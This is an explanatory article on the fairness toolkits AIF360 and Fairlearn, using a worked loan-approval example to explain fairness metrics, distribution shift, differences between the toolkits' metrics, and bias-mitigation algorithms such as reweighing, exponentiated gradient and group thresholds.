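# Fairness toolkits such as AIF360 and Fairlearn, and the case for adding stress tests to them

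## What fairness toolkits measure and what can change after deployment

A fairness toolkit is a software library with metrics for detecting whether a model treats groups of people unequally and, usually, algorithms for reducing the inequality. In *On Comparing Fair Classifiers under Data Bias*, Sharma, Deshpande and Shah (2023) proposed extending the two best-known toolkits, AIF360 and Fairlearn, with tests of how stable a fair algorithm is when its data are biased, routines for comparing algorithms, and a practical checklist built from both.

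The models that fairness toolkits measure are mostly classifiers, programs that learn from past cases to sort new ones into two classes, such as loan applicants to approve or refuse. AIF360 (AI Fairness 360) started at IBM and Fairlearn at Microsoft. Bellamy, Dey and colleagues (2018), in *AI Fairness 360*, counted 71 metrics in the first release of the IBM library, but a large share of them are calculated from the same few counts of right and wrong decisions in each group. Three definitions are enough to follow most of the debate.

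### The metrics

To compute a group metric, a toolkit needs three facts about each person: the true outcome, or label, Y, which is 1 when it is favourable (the applicant would repay); the model's decision Ŷ, which is 1 for an approval; and the sensitive attribute S, a characteristic such as sex or race that defines the groups being compared. A group's base rate, P(Y = 1 | S = g), is the share of people in group g whose true label is favourable. The bar means "among those with".

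Demographic parity holds when every group receives the favourable decision at the same rate:

P(Ŷ = 1 | S = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | S = b)

The true label does not appear in the formula, and Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, objected to the definition on that ground. A lender could approve the creditworthy applicants of one group and an equal proportion of unsuitable applicants from the other, and still pass. A model that predicted every repayment perfectly would fail whenever the groups' base rates differed. They proposed two alternatives. Equal opportunity requires that people who deserve the favourable decision receive it at the same rate in every group, so that the true positive rates match:

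P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, S = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, S = b)

Equalized odds adds the same requirement for people with Y = 0, so that the false positive rates match as well:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, S = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, S = b), for y = 0 and y = 1

A perfect predictor always satisfies both, but they rely heavily on the label. If past discrimination shaped who counts as having "repaid" or "performed well", then equal error rates measured against that record mean little. Fairlearn's maintainers point out this weakness in the user guide page *Common fairness metrics*.

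### A loan example

Suppose a lender tests a model on 1,000 past applicants whom it kept out of the training data, and suppose it somehow knows who would have repaid. (Real lenders seldom learn this about the people they turned down.)

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 600 | 400 |
| Would repay | 300 | 200 |
| Would repay, and approved | 240 | 120 |
| Would default, but approved | 60 | 20 |
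| Base rate | 300/600 = 0.50 | 200/400 = 0.50 |
| Approval rate | 300/600 = 0.50 | 140/400 = 0.35 |
| True positive rate | 240/300 = 0.80 | 120/200 = 0.60 |
| False positive rate | 60/300 = 0.20 | 20/200 = 0.10 |

The model approves 50% of applicants in group A and 35% in group B, a difference of 0.15 and a ratio of 0.70. The true positive gap is 0.20, because the model approves 80% of creditworthy applicants in group A and 60% in group B. The false positive gap is 0.10, because it approves 20% of future defaulters in group A and 10% in group B. The model is therefore stricter with group B in both cases, although the two groups repay equally often.

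The same counts can give different disparity figures in different toolkits. Fairlearn's equalized odds difference is the larger of the two error-rate gaps, here 0.20, while AIF360's average odds difference is their mean, here 0.15 in absolute value. The ratio of 0.70 is below the 0.80 threshold that the "four-fifths rule" treats as a warning sign, but Fairlearn's maintainers advise against using that rule in most settings. It comes from US federal employment law, where it can help establish an initial case of discrimination, and is not a general test of fairness that extends to loans like this one.

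All these figures are also estimates from a sample. A standard approximation gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.12 to 0.28 for the 0.20 gap in true positive rates. With a tenth as many applicants and the same proportions, the interval would run from about −0.06 to 0.46, and the lender could not rule out that the model approves creditworthy applicants from both groups at the same rate. Fan and Wang (2026), in *What Makes a Fairness Gap Actionable?*, argue that toolkits report a disparity, perhaps with an interval, but give no rule for when the evidence justifies intervening. Some teams then retrain a model in response to noise, and others dismiss a real disparity.

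### What can change

More data would narrow those intervals, but they would still estimate the gap only in the population that supplied the data. A distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train or test a model and the data it receives in use. Barrainkua, Gordaliza and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments*, classify shifts by which part of the joint distribution of features X, sensitive attribute S and label Y changes and which part stays the same.

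- **Covariate shift:** the features P(X) change, while P(Y | X, S), the chance of repayment for a person with given features, does not. A recession lowers applicants' incomes, but people on any given income repay as often as before.
- **Label shift:** the share of favourable labels P(Y) changes, while P(X | Y, S) does not. Interest rates rise and more applicants default, but those who repay look the same on paper as earlier repayers did.
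- **Demographic shift:** the group shares P(S) change, while people within each group stay the same. The lender opens branches in a district where most residents belong to group B.

A fourth kind, concept shift, is a change in the conditional relations themselves, as when a new type of job contract makes the same salary a worse guide to repayment. Barrainkua and colleagues add that most real-world shifts combine several kinds. For example, a recession that lowers incomes will probably also raise defaults and may change who applies.

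Biased training data is a separate problem, which can arise even when the population stays the same. The lender's file might be missing the records of many group B borrowers who repaid (under-representation bias), or it might list some of them as defaulters (label bias). The model then learns from a distorted picture of the population. If the test set comes from the same file, it has the same distortion, so a good audit score is weak evidence that the model is fair. Sharma and colleagues corrupt only the training data in their experiments, so they can measure the effect against unaltered test data.

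### One shift, several readings

Suppose that after the lender deploys its model, group B's base rate falls from 0.50 to 0.25, perhaps because a large local employer has closed. Nothing changes in group A. Suppose also that the model's error rates within group B stay the same, so it still approves 60% of those who would repay and 10% of those who would not.

Of 400 new applicants from group B, 100 would repay and 300 would default. The model approves 60 of the first and 30 of the second, 90 people in all, for an approval rate of 0.225. The general formula, in the notation of Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, is

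approval rate = π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR

where π is the group's base rate, and TPR and FPR are its true and false positive rates. For group B this gives 0.25 × 0.60 + 0.75 × 0.10 = 0.225.

| | Group A | Group B at the audit | Group B after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| True positive rate | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| False positive rate | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Approval rate | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.225 |
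| Approved borrowers who repay | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| Correct decisions | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.825 |

The approval gap has grown from 0.15 to 0.275 and the ratio has dropped from 0.70 to 0.45, but the equalized odds gap has not changed. A lender tracking demographic parity would conclude that its model had become much less fair, while one tracking equalized odds for the same model and applicants would see no change. At the audit, approved borrowers in group B repaid more reliably than those in group A, but afterwards they repay less reliably. The model's accuracy on group B has still gone up, because it was always better at refusing defaulters than at identifying repayers, and group B now has more defaulters.

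Asiaee and Aryan prove the general result. When base rates change within groups but the features of repayers and defaulters in each group do not, equalized odds carries over exactly from the old population to the new one. Demographic parity drifts at a rate set by TPR − FPR, so the better a model separates repayers from defaulters, the more its approval rate moves. They also show that a useful model that meets demographic parity at one pair of base rates will miss it at another, unless the changes in the two groups offset each other. In their synthetic test, the equalized odds gap stayed near 0.03 while the parity gap rose from almost zero to more than 0.2. On Adult, a standard dataset of US census records, an unadjusted model had a parity gap of 0.149 when the groups' base rates were 0.20 and 0.25, and 0.216 when they were 0.08 and 0.45.

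Those experiments confirm the algebra, but they aren't evidence that real shifts behave this way, because Asiaee and Aryan built the data so that the features of each kind of person stayed fixed. Without that assumption, the equalized odds gap can change too. Suppose half of group B's applicants have long credit histories and half have short ones, and both halves repay equally often. The model approves 90% of the repayers with long histories but only 30% of those with short ones, which averages to the 60% in the table. If younger people start applying and three quarters of the group now have short histories, the true positive rate falls to 0.25 × 0.90 + 0.75 × 0.30 = 0.45, and the gap with group A widens from 0.20 to 0.35. This is a covariate shift, and group B's base rate remains 0.50. Equalized odds is therefore stable under one kind of shift, and a lender would need to know which kind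 it faced before relying on that stability.

If the mix of groups shifts but the people within each group stay the same, each group's approval and error rates also stay the same, so the gaps don't change, but the overall approval rate does. *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon, 2026) shows that this rate changes linearly with the group shares, and that the most it can change equals the demographic parity gap. For the lender, the overall approval rate would be 0.50 with no applicants from group B and 0.35 with only group B applicants. It was 0.44 at the audit, when group B made up 40% of applicants. If that share rose to 70%, the approval rate would fall to 0.395, and the number of creditworthy group B applicants refused per thousand applicants would rise from 80 to 140. A dashboard with only the gaps would show neither change.

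### Why the metrics conflict

When base rates differ between groups, a model generally cannot satisfy every fairness metric at once. If the lender repaired its model after the shift so that it approved 80% of repayers and 20% of defaulters in group B, as it does in group A, equalized odds would hold. But group B's approval rate would be 0.25 × 0.80 + 0.75 × 0.20 = 0.35, against 0.50 for group A, so demographic parity would fail. Only a model that approved repayers and defaulters equally often could satisfy both. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived a similar conflict for predictive parity, the requirement that a positive prediction be right equally often in each group. She studied COMPAS, a score that US courts use to predict reoffending. In her Florida data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so a score that met predictive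 parity had to produce unequal error rates. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for risk scores in general, with exceptions only for perfect prediction and equal base rates. They also showed that the conflict remains when fairness is only approximate.

A team that wants to shrink a gap therefore has to decide which gap matters for its case, and then at which stage to intervene. Toolkits sort their mitigation algorithms into three stages: pre-processing changes the training data, in-processing changes the training itself, and post-processing changes the outputs of a finished model. The choice often depends on which of these the team has access to. A lender that bought its model from a vendor and cannot retrain it can use only post-processing.

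## How AIF360 and Fairlearn are used to audit a model

By 2018 researchers had proposed at least 21 mathematical definitions of fairness and many algorithms for satisfying particular definitions. Developers had little help in choosing among them. Many of the open-source libraries then available could measure bias but not reduce it. Bellamy and colleagues built AIF360 to do both. They wanted to bring research methods into industrial use and give researchers a common framework for sharing and comparing algorithms.

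The argument for a shared library is mostly practical. Without one, a developer who wants to try a method from a paper has to write the code from scratch and might get it wrong. The nine mitigation algorithms in the first release of AIF360 all work through the same few commands, modelled on the widely used Python library scikit-learn. Automated tests check every proposed change to the code. A researcher with a new algorithm can compare it with older ones on the same data and with the same formulas. Bellamy and colleagues compared all nine this way on three datasets. Within days of the release, an outside researcher offered to add his group's algorithm and reported that the work had taken little time, although the AIF360 team conceded that they could not generalise from one user.

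AIF360 began as a summer project at IBM's laboratories in India and the United States, according to IBM Research's *Introducing AI Fairness 360*. Fairlearn started at Microsoft in May 2018 as code to accompany a research paper on a single mitigation method. The white paper *Fairlearn* (Bird, Dudík and colleagues, 2020) reports that some of the researchers behind the method took it to practitioners and found that measuring unfairness was a common need, while reducing it in a two-class model was a fairly rare one. Measurement therefore became a main part of the library. The project moved to independent governance in 2021, according to a later paper also titled *Fairlearn* (Weerts, Dudík and colleagues, 2023).

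### AIF360's datasets, metrics and explanations

An auditor using AIF360 first loads a table of cases and specifies which column is the label, which label value is favourable, which column is the sensitive attribute, and which group is "privileged", meaning historically at an advantage. The auditor then puts the model's decisions into a second dataset of the same form. When a mitigation algorithm changes a dataset, the toolkit creates a new one linked to the original, so the auditor can trace each change.

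The metrics come in two main classes. `BinaryLabelDatasetMetric` takes a single dataset and compares the groups' base rates, so a team can use it before training a model. `ClassificationMetric` takes the true labels and the model's decisions, and compares approval rates and error rates. For the lender in the previous section, the dataset metric would give a difference of 0, because half the applicants in each group would repay. The classification metric would give −0.15 for demographic parity, which is group B's approval rate minus group A's.

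The dataset metric is useful, but it depends on correct labels. If the lender's file wrongly listed 40 of group B's 200 repayers as defaulters, group B's recorded base rate would be 0.40 and the metric would be −0.10, the same as if those 40 people had really defaulted.

Besides group gaps, the 71 metrics in AIF360's first release include measures of individual fairness, such as whether similar people receive similar labels. Bellamy and colleagues argue that a large number is needed because no metric is best in every context. But even people familiar with AI were overwhelmed by early mock-ups of the team's web demonstration, in which they had to pick a dataset, one or two sensitive attributes and one of up to five metrics. The team therefore reduced the opening choice to one of three datasets.

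AIF360 also has explainers, which in the first release were basic reporting tools. One prints a metric's value in a sentence, and another includes the metric's definition and the value it would have without bias. Current versions add detectors, which search for subgroups that a model treats unequally. In AIF360's tutorial on advertising data, the user finds a biased subgroup with a detector, then measures and reduces the bias.

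### Fairlearn's MetricFrame

Fairlearn's main auditing tool, MetricFrame, accepts almost any function that compares true values with predictions, and calculates it for the whole dataset and for each group. The function can come from Fairlearn or scikit-learn, or the user can write one. For example, a user could write a function that adds up the value of the loans that a model refused to people who would have repaid. MetricFrame compares all the groups and returns the largest difference or the smallest ratio, so the user does not need to name a privileged group.

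For the lender, the code might look like this:

```python
from fairlearn.metrics import (MetricFrame, count, selection_rate,
                               true_positive_rate, false_positive_rate)

audit = MetricFrame(
    metrics={"approved": selection_rate,
             "tpr": true_positive_rate,
             "fpr": false_positive_rate,
             "count": count},
    y_true=would_repay,
    y_pred=model_decision,
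    sensitive_features=group,
    n_boot=1000, ci_quantiles=[0.025, 0.975], random_state=0)

audit.by_group          # each metric for group A and group B
audit.difference()      # approved 0.15, tpr 0.20, fpr 0.10
audit.difference_ci()   # the ends of a 95% interval for each gap
```

The last line of settings turns on bootstrapping, a way of estimating uncertainty by resampling. Fairlearn randomly draws 1,000 applicants with replacement from the original 1,000, so some appear several times and others not at all, and recalculates every metric. It repeats this `n_boot` times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. Fairlearn's *Confidence Interval Estimation* states that about 100 repetitions can be enough for reasonable estimates. More repetitions make the interval steadier but cannot correct for a sample that does not represent the population, which the same guide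 describes as likely to be the most troublesome limitation in practice.

A positive lower end on one of these intervals doesn't prove a disparity. `difference()` returns the largest value minus the smallest, so neither the result nor its bootstrap interval can be negative. The previous section gave an interval of −0.06 to 0.46 for the true positive gap in a test set of 100 applicants, but Fairlearn's interval for the same data would start at about zero or slightly above it. To see whether the gap could run in either direction, a lender would have to calculate group A's rate minus group B's in each resample.

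### An audit of the loan model

Fairlearn's *Performing a Fairness Assessment* divides an audit into four steps: identify the harms, identify the groups at risk, quantify the harms, and compare them across groups. Fairlearn's metrics suit two types of harm. An allocation harm occurs when a system unfairly withholds an opportunity such as a loan or a job. A quality-of-service harm occurs when a system works worse for some people than for others, as when a speech recogniser makes more mistakes with one dialect. Bird and colleagues say that the library does not directly address stereotyping or demeaning output.

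Suppose the lender worries most about refusing people who would have repaid. That is an allocation harm, and the true positive rate measures it. If defaulting on a loan also does lasting damage to the borrower, the false positive rate matters too.

The lender then chooses the groups. Groups A and B might be too broad, because a model can treat women and men alike on average, and older and younger people alike on average, while treating young women badly. MetricFrame can take several sensitive attributes at once and calculate every metric for each combination. It can also take "control features", which divide applicants into bands so that groups are compared only within each band. For example, a lender would expect approval rates to rise with income, so it might compare groups A and B at the same income. Fairlearn's *Intersecting Groups* cautions that past discrimination may have affected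 income itself.

Dividing the data can reverse a finding. Fairlearn's guide to common metrics gives the example of graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in 1973. Men were more likely than women to get in overall, but only four of 85 departments showed a bias against women, and six showed a bias against men. Women had tended to apply to the more competitive departments.

It can also quickly leave very few people in each group, even with a moderately large evaluation dataset (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024). Suppose that 40 of group B's 400 applicants are under 25, that 20 of those 40 would repay, and that the model approves 8 of the 20. The true positive rate is 0.40, compared with 0.62 for older repayers in group B (112 of 180). But the usual approximation gives a 95% interval for the difference of about 0 to 0.45, which ranges from no disparity to a severe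 one.

Fairlearn's maintainers strongly recommend adding `count` to the metrics whenever groups intersect, so that small groups are visible. For error rates, however, `count` overstates the relevant sample size. It would return 40 for the young applicants in group B, but their true positive rate depends only on the 20 who would repay. A lender can write a one-line function to count those people instead. Testing more subgroups also makes it more likely that one will look bad by chance.

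Many audits end by comparing candidate models. Fairlearn's `plot_model_comparison` draws each model as a point, with overall performance on one axis and a fairness metric on the other. The lender's current model, with 78% of decisions correct and a true positive gap of 0.20, might appear next to an alternative with 76% correct and a gap of 0.05. The plot shows the trade-off, but the lender still has to decide whether the smaller gap is worth the additional mistakes.

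An auditor also has to check whether the ranking of models is reliable. When Bellamy and colleagues compared algorithms, they repeated the work over 25 random divisions of each dataset into training, validation and test sets. The fairness metrics varied much more than accuracy did, and the uncertainty was substantially higher on German Credit, which has only 1,000 records, so one division could easily favour the wrong model. Repeating the split protects well against that kind of luck, but not against biased data or a later shift, because all 25 divisions of a dataset came from the same data.

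### Different summaries of the same errors

The previous section gave two summaries of the loan model's error-rate gaps, 0.15 from AIF360 and 0.20 from Fairlearn. The toolkits also treat the signs of the gaps differently. AIF360's average odds difference keeps them, and subtracts the privileged group's rates from the other group's. If group A is the privileged group, the result is

((0.10 − 0.20) + (0.60 − 0.80)) / 2 = −0.15

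Fairlearn's equalized odds difference ignores the signs of the gaps. By default it returns the larger gap, and when set to return the mean, it gives 0.15, not −0.15. AIF360 currently also has a metric that returns the larger gap and another that averages the gaps without their signs. An auditor comparing reports from the two toolkits therefore needs the function's name and settings as well as the number.

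Whether the gaps keep their signs matters more than whether a metric takes their mean or their maximum. If the model approved 40% of group B's defaulters instead of 10%, and everything else stayed the same, the false positive gap would be +0.20 and the true positive gap −0.20, so their mean would be zero.

| Function | Loan model | With a false positive rate of 0.40 in group B |
|---|---|---|
| AIF360, `average_odds_difference` | −0.15 | 0.00 |
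| AIF360, `average_abs_odds_difference` | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| AIF360, `equalized_odds_difference` | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Fairlearn, `equalized_odds_difference` (default) | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Fairlearn, `equalized_odds_difference` with `agg="mean"` | 0.15 | 0.20 |

AIF360's documentation describes an average odds difference of 0 as a sign of equality of odds, but that is wrong in this example. The model refuses creditworthy applicants from group B twice as often as those from group A, and it also approves twice as large a share of group B's defaulters. Checking demographic parity would not reveal the problem either, since the model now approves half of each group. The average odds difference and the demographic parity difference are always equal when half of each group would repay, as here, because a group's approval rate is then the mean of its true and false positive rates.

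When a contributor proposed adding AIF360's average odds metric to Fairlearn, the maintainers noticed that the gaps in the two rates can cancel each other out. One maintainer wrote that this seemed to defeat the purpose of looking at the two rates separately. In the discussion, *ENH added agg argument to equalized odds difference and ratio to support "average odds"*, they settled on a version that uses absolute values. A user raised the same objection on AIF360's *Issues* page in April 2024. Using AIF360's absolute version of the metric avoids the problem, as does reporting the two gaps separately.

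With more than two groups, the auditor must also decide how to combine the gaps between them. *Beyond Base Metric* (Monnier, George and colleagues, 2026) found that most work on intersecting groups reports the worst gap, and showed that another choice can reverse which of two models looks fairer. Suppose one model has true positive rates of 0.80, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.60 in four subgroups, and another has 0.80, 0.80, 0.62 and 0.62. The worst gap is 0.20 for the first model and 0.18 for the second, so the second looks fairer. Averaging the gaps over all six pairs of subgroups gives 0.10 for the first and 0.12 for the second, so the first looks fairer. Someone who cares most about the worst-off subgroup and someone who cares about how many people lose out can reasonably prefer different models, which is a good reason to publish the table of rates along with any single score.

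### What the current versions lack

The audit so far describes one model on one set of data. Fairlearn's *Frequently asked questions* says that after deployment, users should check for data drift within the vulnerable subgroups that the audit identified and ask whether the actual harms match the expected ones. The library has no dedicated routine for this. A lender could run the same MetricFrame on each month's applications, but only the approval rates would be available immediately, because error rates depend on loan outcomes, which may take years to observe.

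The maintainers also write that Fairlearn has no automated tool to recommend a mitigation algorithm, and that they have no concrete plans for detecting bias in datasets. AIF360 does measure disparities in datasets, but it cannot tell a recording error from a real difference, as the example of the 40 wrongly listed borrowers showed.

Neither toolkit's documentation lists a routine that injects bias into data or simulates a distribution shift. AIF360's *Python Module Index* lists modules for datasets, metrics, explainers, detectors, mitigation algorithms and utilities. Fairlearn's *Table of Contents*, from version 0.12.0, covers a similar range without explainers or detectors. Fairlearn's *v0.13.0* added a pre-processing algorithm, and its *v0.14.0*, released in June 2026, consists mainly of compatibility work and fixes.

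A user can still build simple tests from the existing parts. MetricFrame accepts a weight for each person, so the lender could give group B's repayers a weight of 0.5 and its defaulters a weight of 1.5, which lowers the group's base rate from 0.50 to 0.25. The weighted approval rate is then (120 × 0.5 + 20 × 1.5) / 400 = 0.225, the same figure as in the previous section for the shift after the employer closed. This takes a few lines of code and no new data, but the lender has to think of the test and choose a plausible size for the shift. Weighting the test set also cannot show how biased training data would affect the model. To measure that, the lender must corrupt the training data and retrain the model at each level of bias.

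## How the toolkits' algorithms reduce measured bias

A lender that finds a gap can choose among many algorithms for closing it. In *OxonFair*, Delaney, Fu and colleagues (2024) counted more than ten in AIF360 and five in Fairlearn. Bellamy and colleagues built shared commands into AIF360 that make it easy to swap one algorithm for another, but different algorithms can have very different consequences for the people in each group.

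Suppose the lender trains its model on 900 past loans, and income is the only useful feature in the file.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Repaid, high income | 240 | 60 |
| Repaid, low income | 60 | 40 |
| Defaulted, high income | 60 | 20 |
| Defaulted, low income | 240 | 180 |
| Base rate | 300/600 = 0.50 | 100/300 = 0.33 |

Most borrowers with high incomes repaid and most with low incomes defaulted, so the most accurate model approves everyone with a high income and refuses everyone else. It has the same error rates as the loan model in the earlier audit, with true positive rates of 0.80 for group A and 0.60 for group B, and false positive rates of 0.20 for group A and 0.10 for group B. It approves 50% of group A and 27% of group B, and 80% of its decisions are correct.

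### Reweighing

Deleting the group column, the simplest remedy, often fails. Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, trained decision trees on US census data to predict who had a high income. The trees favoured men by 16.5 percentage points with sex in the data and 16.7 points without it, because other features carried much the same information. On Dutch census data, removing sex roughly halved the gap, from 35 points to 18.

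One of their alternatives, reweighing, keeps every record as it is but changes how much it counts in training. Each record gets the weight

P(S = s) × P(Y = y) / P(S = s, Y = y)

Each record's weight is the share of records that would have its group and label if the two were independent, divided by the share that actually do. For repaid loans in group B, the weight is (300/900 × 400/900) / (100/900) = 1.33.

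| | Loans | Weight | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, repaid | 300 | 0.89 | 266.7 |
| Group A, defaulted | 300 | 1.11 | 333.3 |
| Group B, repaid | 100 | 1.33 | 133.3 |
| Group B, defaulted | 200 | 0.83 | 166.7 |

Both groups now have a weighted base rate of 0.444, the same as the whole file. AIF360 calculates these four weights and multiplies any existing record weights by them. If a learning algorithm can't use weights, the lender can duplicate some records and drop others in the same proportions. A more intrusive method, which Kamiran and Calders call massaging, changes labels. Here it would relabel 34 of group B's defaulters as repayers and 34 of group A's repayers as defaulters, starting with the borderline cases.

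A model trained on balanced data can still make unbalanced decisions. After reweighing, high-income borrowers in the loan file count as 293 repaid and 83 defaulted, and low-income borrowers as 107 repaid and 417 defaulted. The most accurate model still approves high-income borrowers and refuses low-income ones, so the approval gap stays at 0.23. Reweighing stops a model from gaining accuracy by using group membership alone to predict default, but group B still has fewer people with high incomes. In Kamiran and Calders' census experiments, reweighing reduced the gap and kept accuracy high, but massaging and a form of resampling that targets borderline cases generally did better.

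The method assumes that group and label would be independent in a fair dataset. If group B's borrowers actually default more often, the weighted data misstates their default rate. If both groups actually repay half the time but the file is missing half of group B's repayers, the weights make the two groups' repayment rates equal, but at 0.444 instead of 0.50. The weights also don't correct the labels of repayers recorded as defaulters.

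Kamiran and Calders also calculated how much accuracy a perfect predictor must lose to achieve demographic parity when the labels are right. The minimum loss is the smaller group's share of the data multiplied by the gap removed. For the loan file, this is 1/3 × 0.167, or 5.6 percentage points, which corresponds to approving 50 of group B's defaulters. If the total number of loans has to stay the same, the loss is 7.4 points. Kamiran and Calders conceded that insisting on accuracy is debatable when a biased process produced the labels, since some decisions counted as errors might be correct.

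### Exponentiated gradient and grid search

Microsoft first wrote Fairlearn for a method that builds the fairness requirement into training. Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, look for the model h with the fewest errors among those that meet a constraint. For demographic parity, each group's approval rate must be within ε of the overall rate:

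minimise err(h) subject to |P(h = 1 | S = s) − P(h = 1)| ≤ ε for every group s

"A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification" writes fairness constraints on a model h in the form Mμ(h) ≤ c. Here μ(h) is a list of averages such as approval rates, M combines them into gaps, and c sets how large each gap may be. Demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds fit this form. Predictive parity does not, because it concerns only the people the model approves, and that group changes with the model.

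Most training software cannot enforce a constraint like this, but much of it can treat some errors as more costly than others. The method therefore gives each constraint a multiplier λ, which acts as a price for violating it, and adds the total to the error:

L(h, λ) = err(h) + λ · (Mμ(h) − c)

Once the multipliers are fixed, minimising L is an ordinary training problem in which each person has one penalty for approval and another for refusal. With two groups and demographic parity, the multipliers raise the penalty for approving people in one group and lower it for the other. The increase and the decrease must be equal after each is multiplied by its group's share of the data. Group A is twice as large as group B in the loan file, so an increase of 0.2 for group A goes with a decrease of 0.4 for group B.

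| | Cost of approving | Cost of refusing | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, repaid | 0.2 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Group A, defaulted | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Group B, repaid | −0.4 | 1 | 1.4 |
| Group B, defaulted | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |

In the reductions method, the learner uses the decision with the lower penalty as each person's label and the difference between the two penalties as the weight. Reweighing uses similar weights but sets them once, from the data alone. The reductions method trains a model, measures the gaps between groups, changes the penalties and trains again.

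Exponentiated gradient is the rule for updating the multipliers. In the first round the surcharges and discounts cancel out, so the first model is the ordinary one. After each round, the algorithm uses an exponential formula to raise the multipliers on the constraints that the latest model violated and lower the others. Agarwal and colleagues describe this as a game in which one player picks models and the other picks multipliers. The algorithm stops when neither player could gain more than a small amount by changing its choice. It then returns all the models and draws one at random to decide each applicant's case.

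The loan file shows why a mixture of models can be necessary. Suppose the model may use both income and group. While the penalty on group A is below about 0.32, the algorithm selects the original model, which has a gap of 0.23 in group A's favour. Just above that point, it selects a model that also approves everyone in group B, which gives a gap of 0.50 in group B's favour. No single model falls between these two, because the file has only two income levels. If the lender uses the original model for 68% of decisions and the second for 32%, it approves half of each group, and 75% of decisions are correct. But two people in group B with the same low income can then get different decisions.

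A lender that finds this unacceptable can use grid search, which trains a model for each of many settings of the multipliers and keeps the one with the best trade-off. For the loan file, the lender would have to choose between gaps of 0.23 and 0.50. Real data has more features, so the steps between models are usually smaller. Agarwal and colleagues found that grid search performed almost as well as the mixture on test data. Grid search becomes too slow with many groups because the number of quantities to vary grows, from one with two groups and demographic parity to six with four groups and equalized odds.

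In either version, a tolerance of ε allows a gap of up to 2ε between two groups, because each can be within ε of the overall rate but on opposite sides of it. *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a proposal for standard information sheets on mitigation methods, includes this warning for grid search in AIF360.

In Agarwal and colleagues' 2018 experiments on four datasets, the reductions method generally matched or beat reweighing, relabelling and the group thresholds of Hardt and colleagues. Reweighing often left substantial disparity, while the thresholds removed almost all of it but sometimes caused more errors. The training and test records came from the same files. This fits the method's theory, which guarantees the fairness constraint only for new people from the same population. The guarantee is also looser for small groups.

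Fairlearn's reductions method has little effect when a model has memorised its training data. Delaney and colleagues trained a decision tree on the Adult dataset with the software's default settings. The tree classified every training record correctly, so the true positive rate was 100% in both groups and the method had no gap to correct. On test data the gap was 8.8 percentage points. Their own toolkit, OxonFair, sets thresholds on separate validation data, and it left a gap of 1.1 points at the same accuracy. A lender can avoid much of this problem by limiting the size of its trees. Delaney and colleagues did this in another experiment, where training and test errors were similar.

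Prejudice remover, an older in-processing method that Kamishima and colleagues developed in 2011 and 2012, trains a logistic regression with a penalty that grows with the statistical dependence between the predictions and the sensitive attribute. The user sets the penalty's weight. Agarwal and colleagues group it with methods that work only with particular kinds of model and usually need strong assumptions about the data for their guarantees to hold.

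### Group-specific thresholds

Hardt and colleagues' method changes how the lender acts on the model's output without changing the model. Suppose the lender has only the model's yes-or-no decisions for the 1,000 audited applicants, of whom half in each group would repay. For each group, the lender can choose the probability of approving someone the model approved and the probability of approving someone the model refused. Finding the four probabilities that satisfy equalized odds with the fewest errors is a linear program, which software solves quickly.

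The solution is to approve only a random 78% of the people in group A whom the model approved and, in group B, everyone the model approved plus a random 6% of those it refused.

| Expected result | Group A before | Group A after | Group B before | Group B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repayers approved | 240 of 300 | 188 of 300 | 120 of 200 | 125 of 200 |
| Defaulters approved | 60 of 300 | 47 of 300 | 20 of 200 | 31 of 200 |
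| Correct decisions | 80% | 73% | 75% | 73% |

Both groups now have a true positive rate of 0.625 and a false positive rate of 0.156. About 52 fewer creditworthy people in group A get a loan, and 5 more in group B do.

A lender with access to the model's scores can do better, because it can change decisions for the people closest to the cut-off instead of for people picked at random. For equal opportunity, it needs only one threshold per group, set so that the same share of repayers passes in each group. Equalized odds is harder, since a single threshold determines both error rates, and there may be no useful pair of thresholds at which both rates match across groups. Hardt and colleagues therefore allow two thresholds within a group. The lender approves everyone above the upper one, refuses everyone below the lower one, and decides by a weighted coin flip in between. At any given false positive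 rate, the highest true positive rate that all groups can share is the one the lender can reach for the group where the scores work worst.

The method relies on correct labels and on error rates that stay the same after deployment. It also does not identify the cause of a gap. Hardt and colleagues constructed two cases with identical distributions of labels, groups and scores. The best score uses group membership directly in the first case and only wealth in the second, where wealth determines repayment and happens to differ between groups. The algorithm would make the same correction in both cases, although many people would judge them differently.

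Reject option classification, a 2012 method, changes only the model's least certain decisions. If the usual cut-off is a 50% chance of repayment, the lender might approve everyone in group B with a score between 40% and 60% and refuse everyone in group A in the same range. This amounts to a threshold of 40% for group B and 60% for group A. The method assumes that unfair decisions are concentrated near the cut-off, as Kamiran and Calders also did when they resampled borderline records.

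Calibrated equalized odds, which Pleiss and colleagues proposed in 2017, starts from scores that are calibrated within each group, so that about 70% of borrowers given a 70% chance of repaying do repay. It keeps the scores calibrated but can equalise only the false positive rate, the false negative rate, or one weighted combination of the two. It randomly selects a share of the group with the lower error rate and replaces their scores with that group's base rate. This raises the group's error rate to match the other group's, whose predictions don't change.

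### What the lender has to supply

| Algorithm | Sensitive attribute when fitting | Sensitive attribute at prediction | Access to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighing | Yes | No | Retrain once, with weights |
| Exponentiated gradient, grid search | Yes | No | Retrain many times |
| Prejudice remover | Yes | Yes | Replace it with a special logistic regression |
| Group thresholds | Yes | Yes | Scores or decisions |
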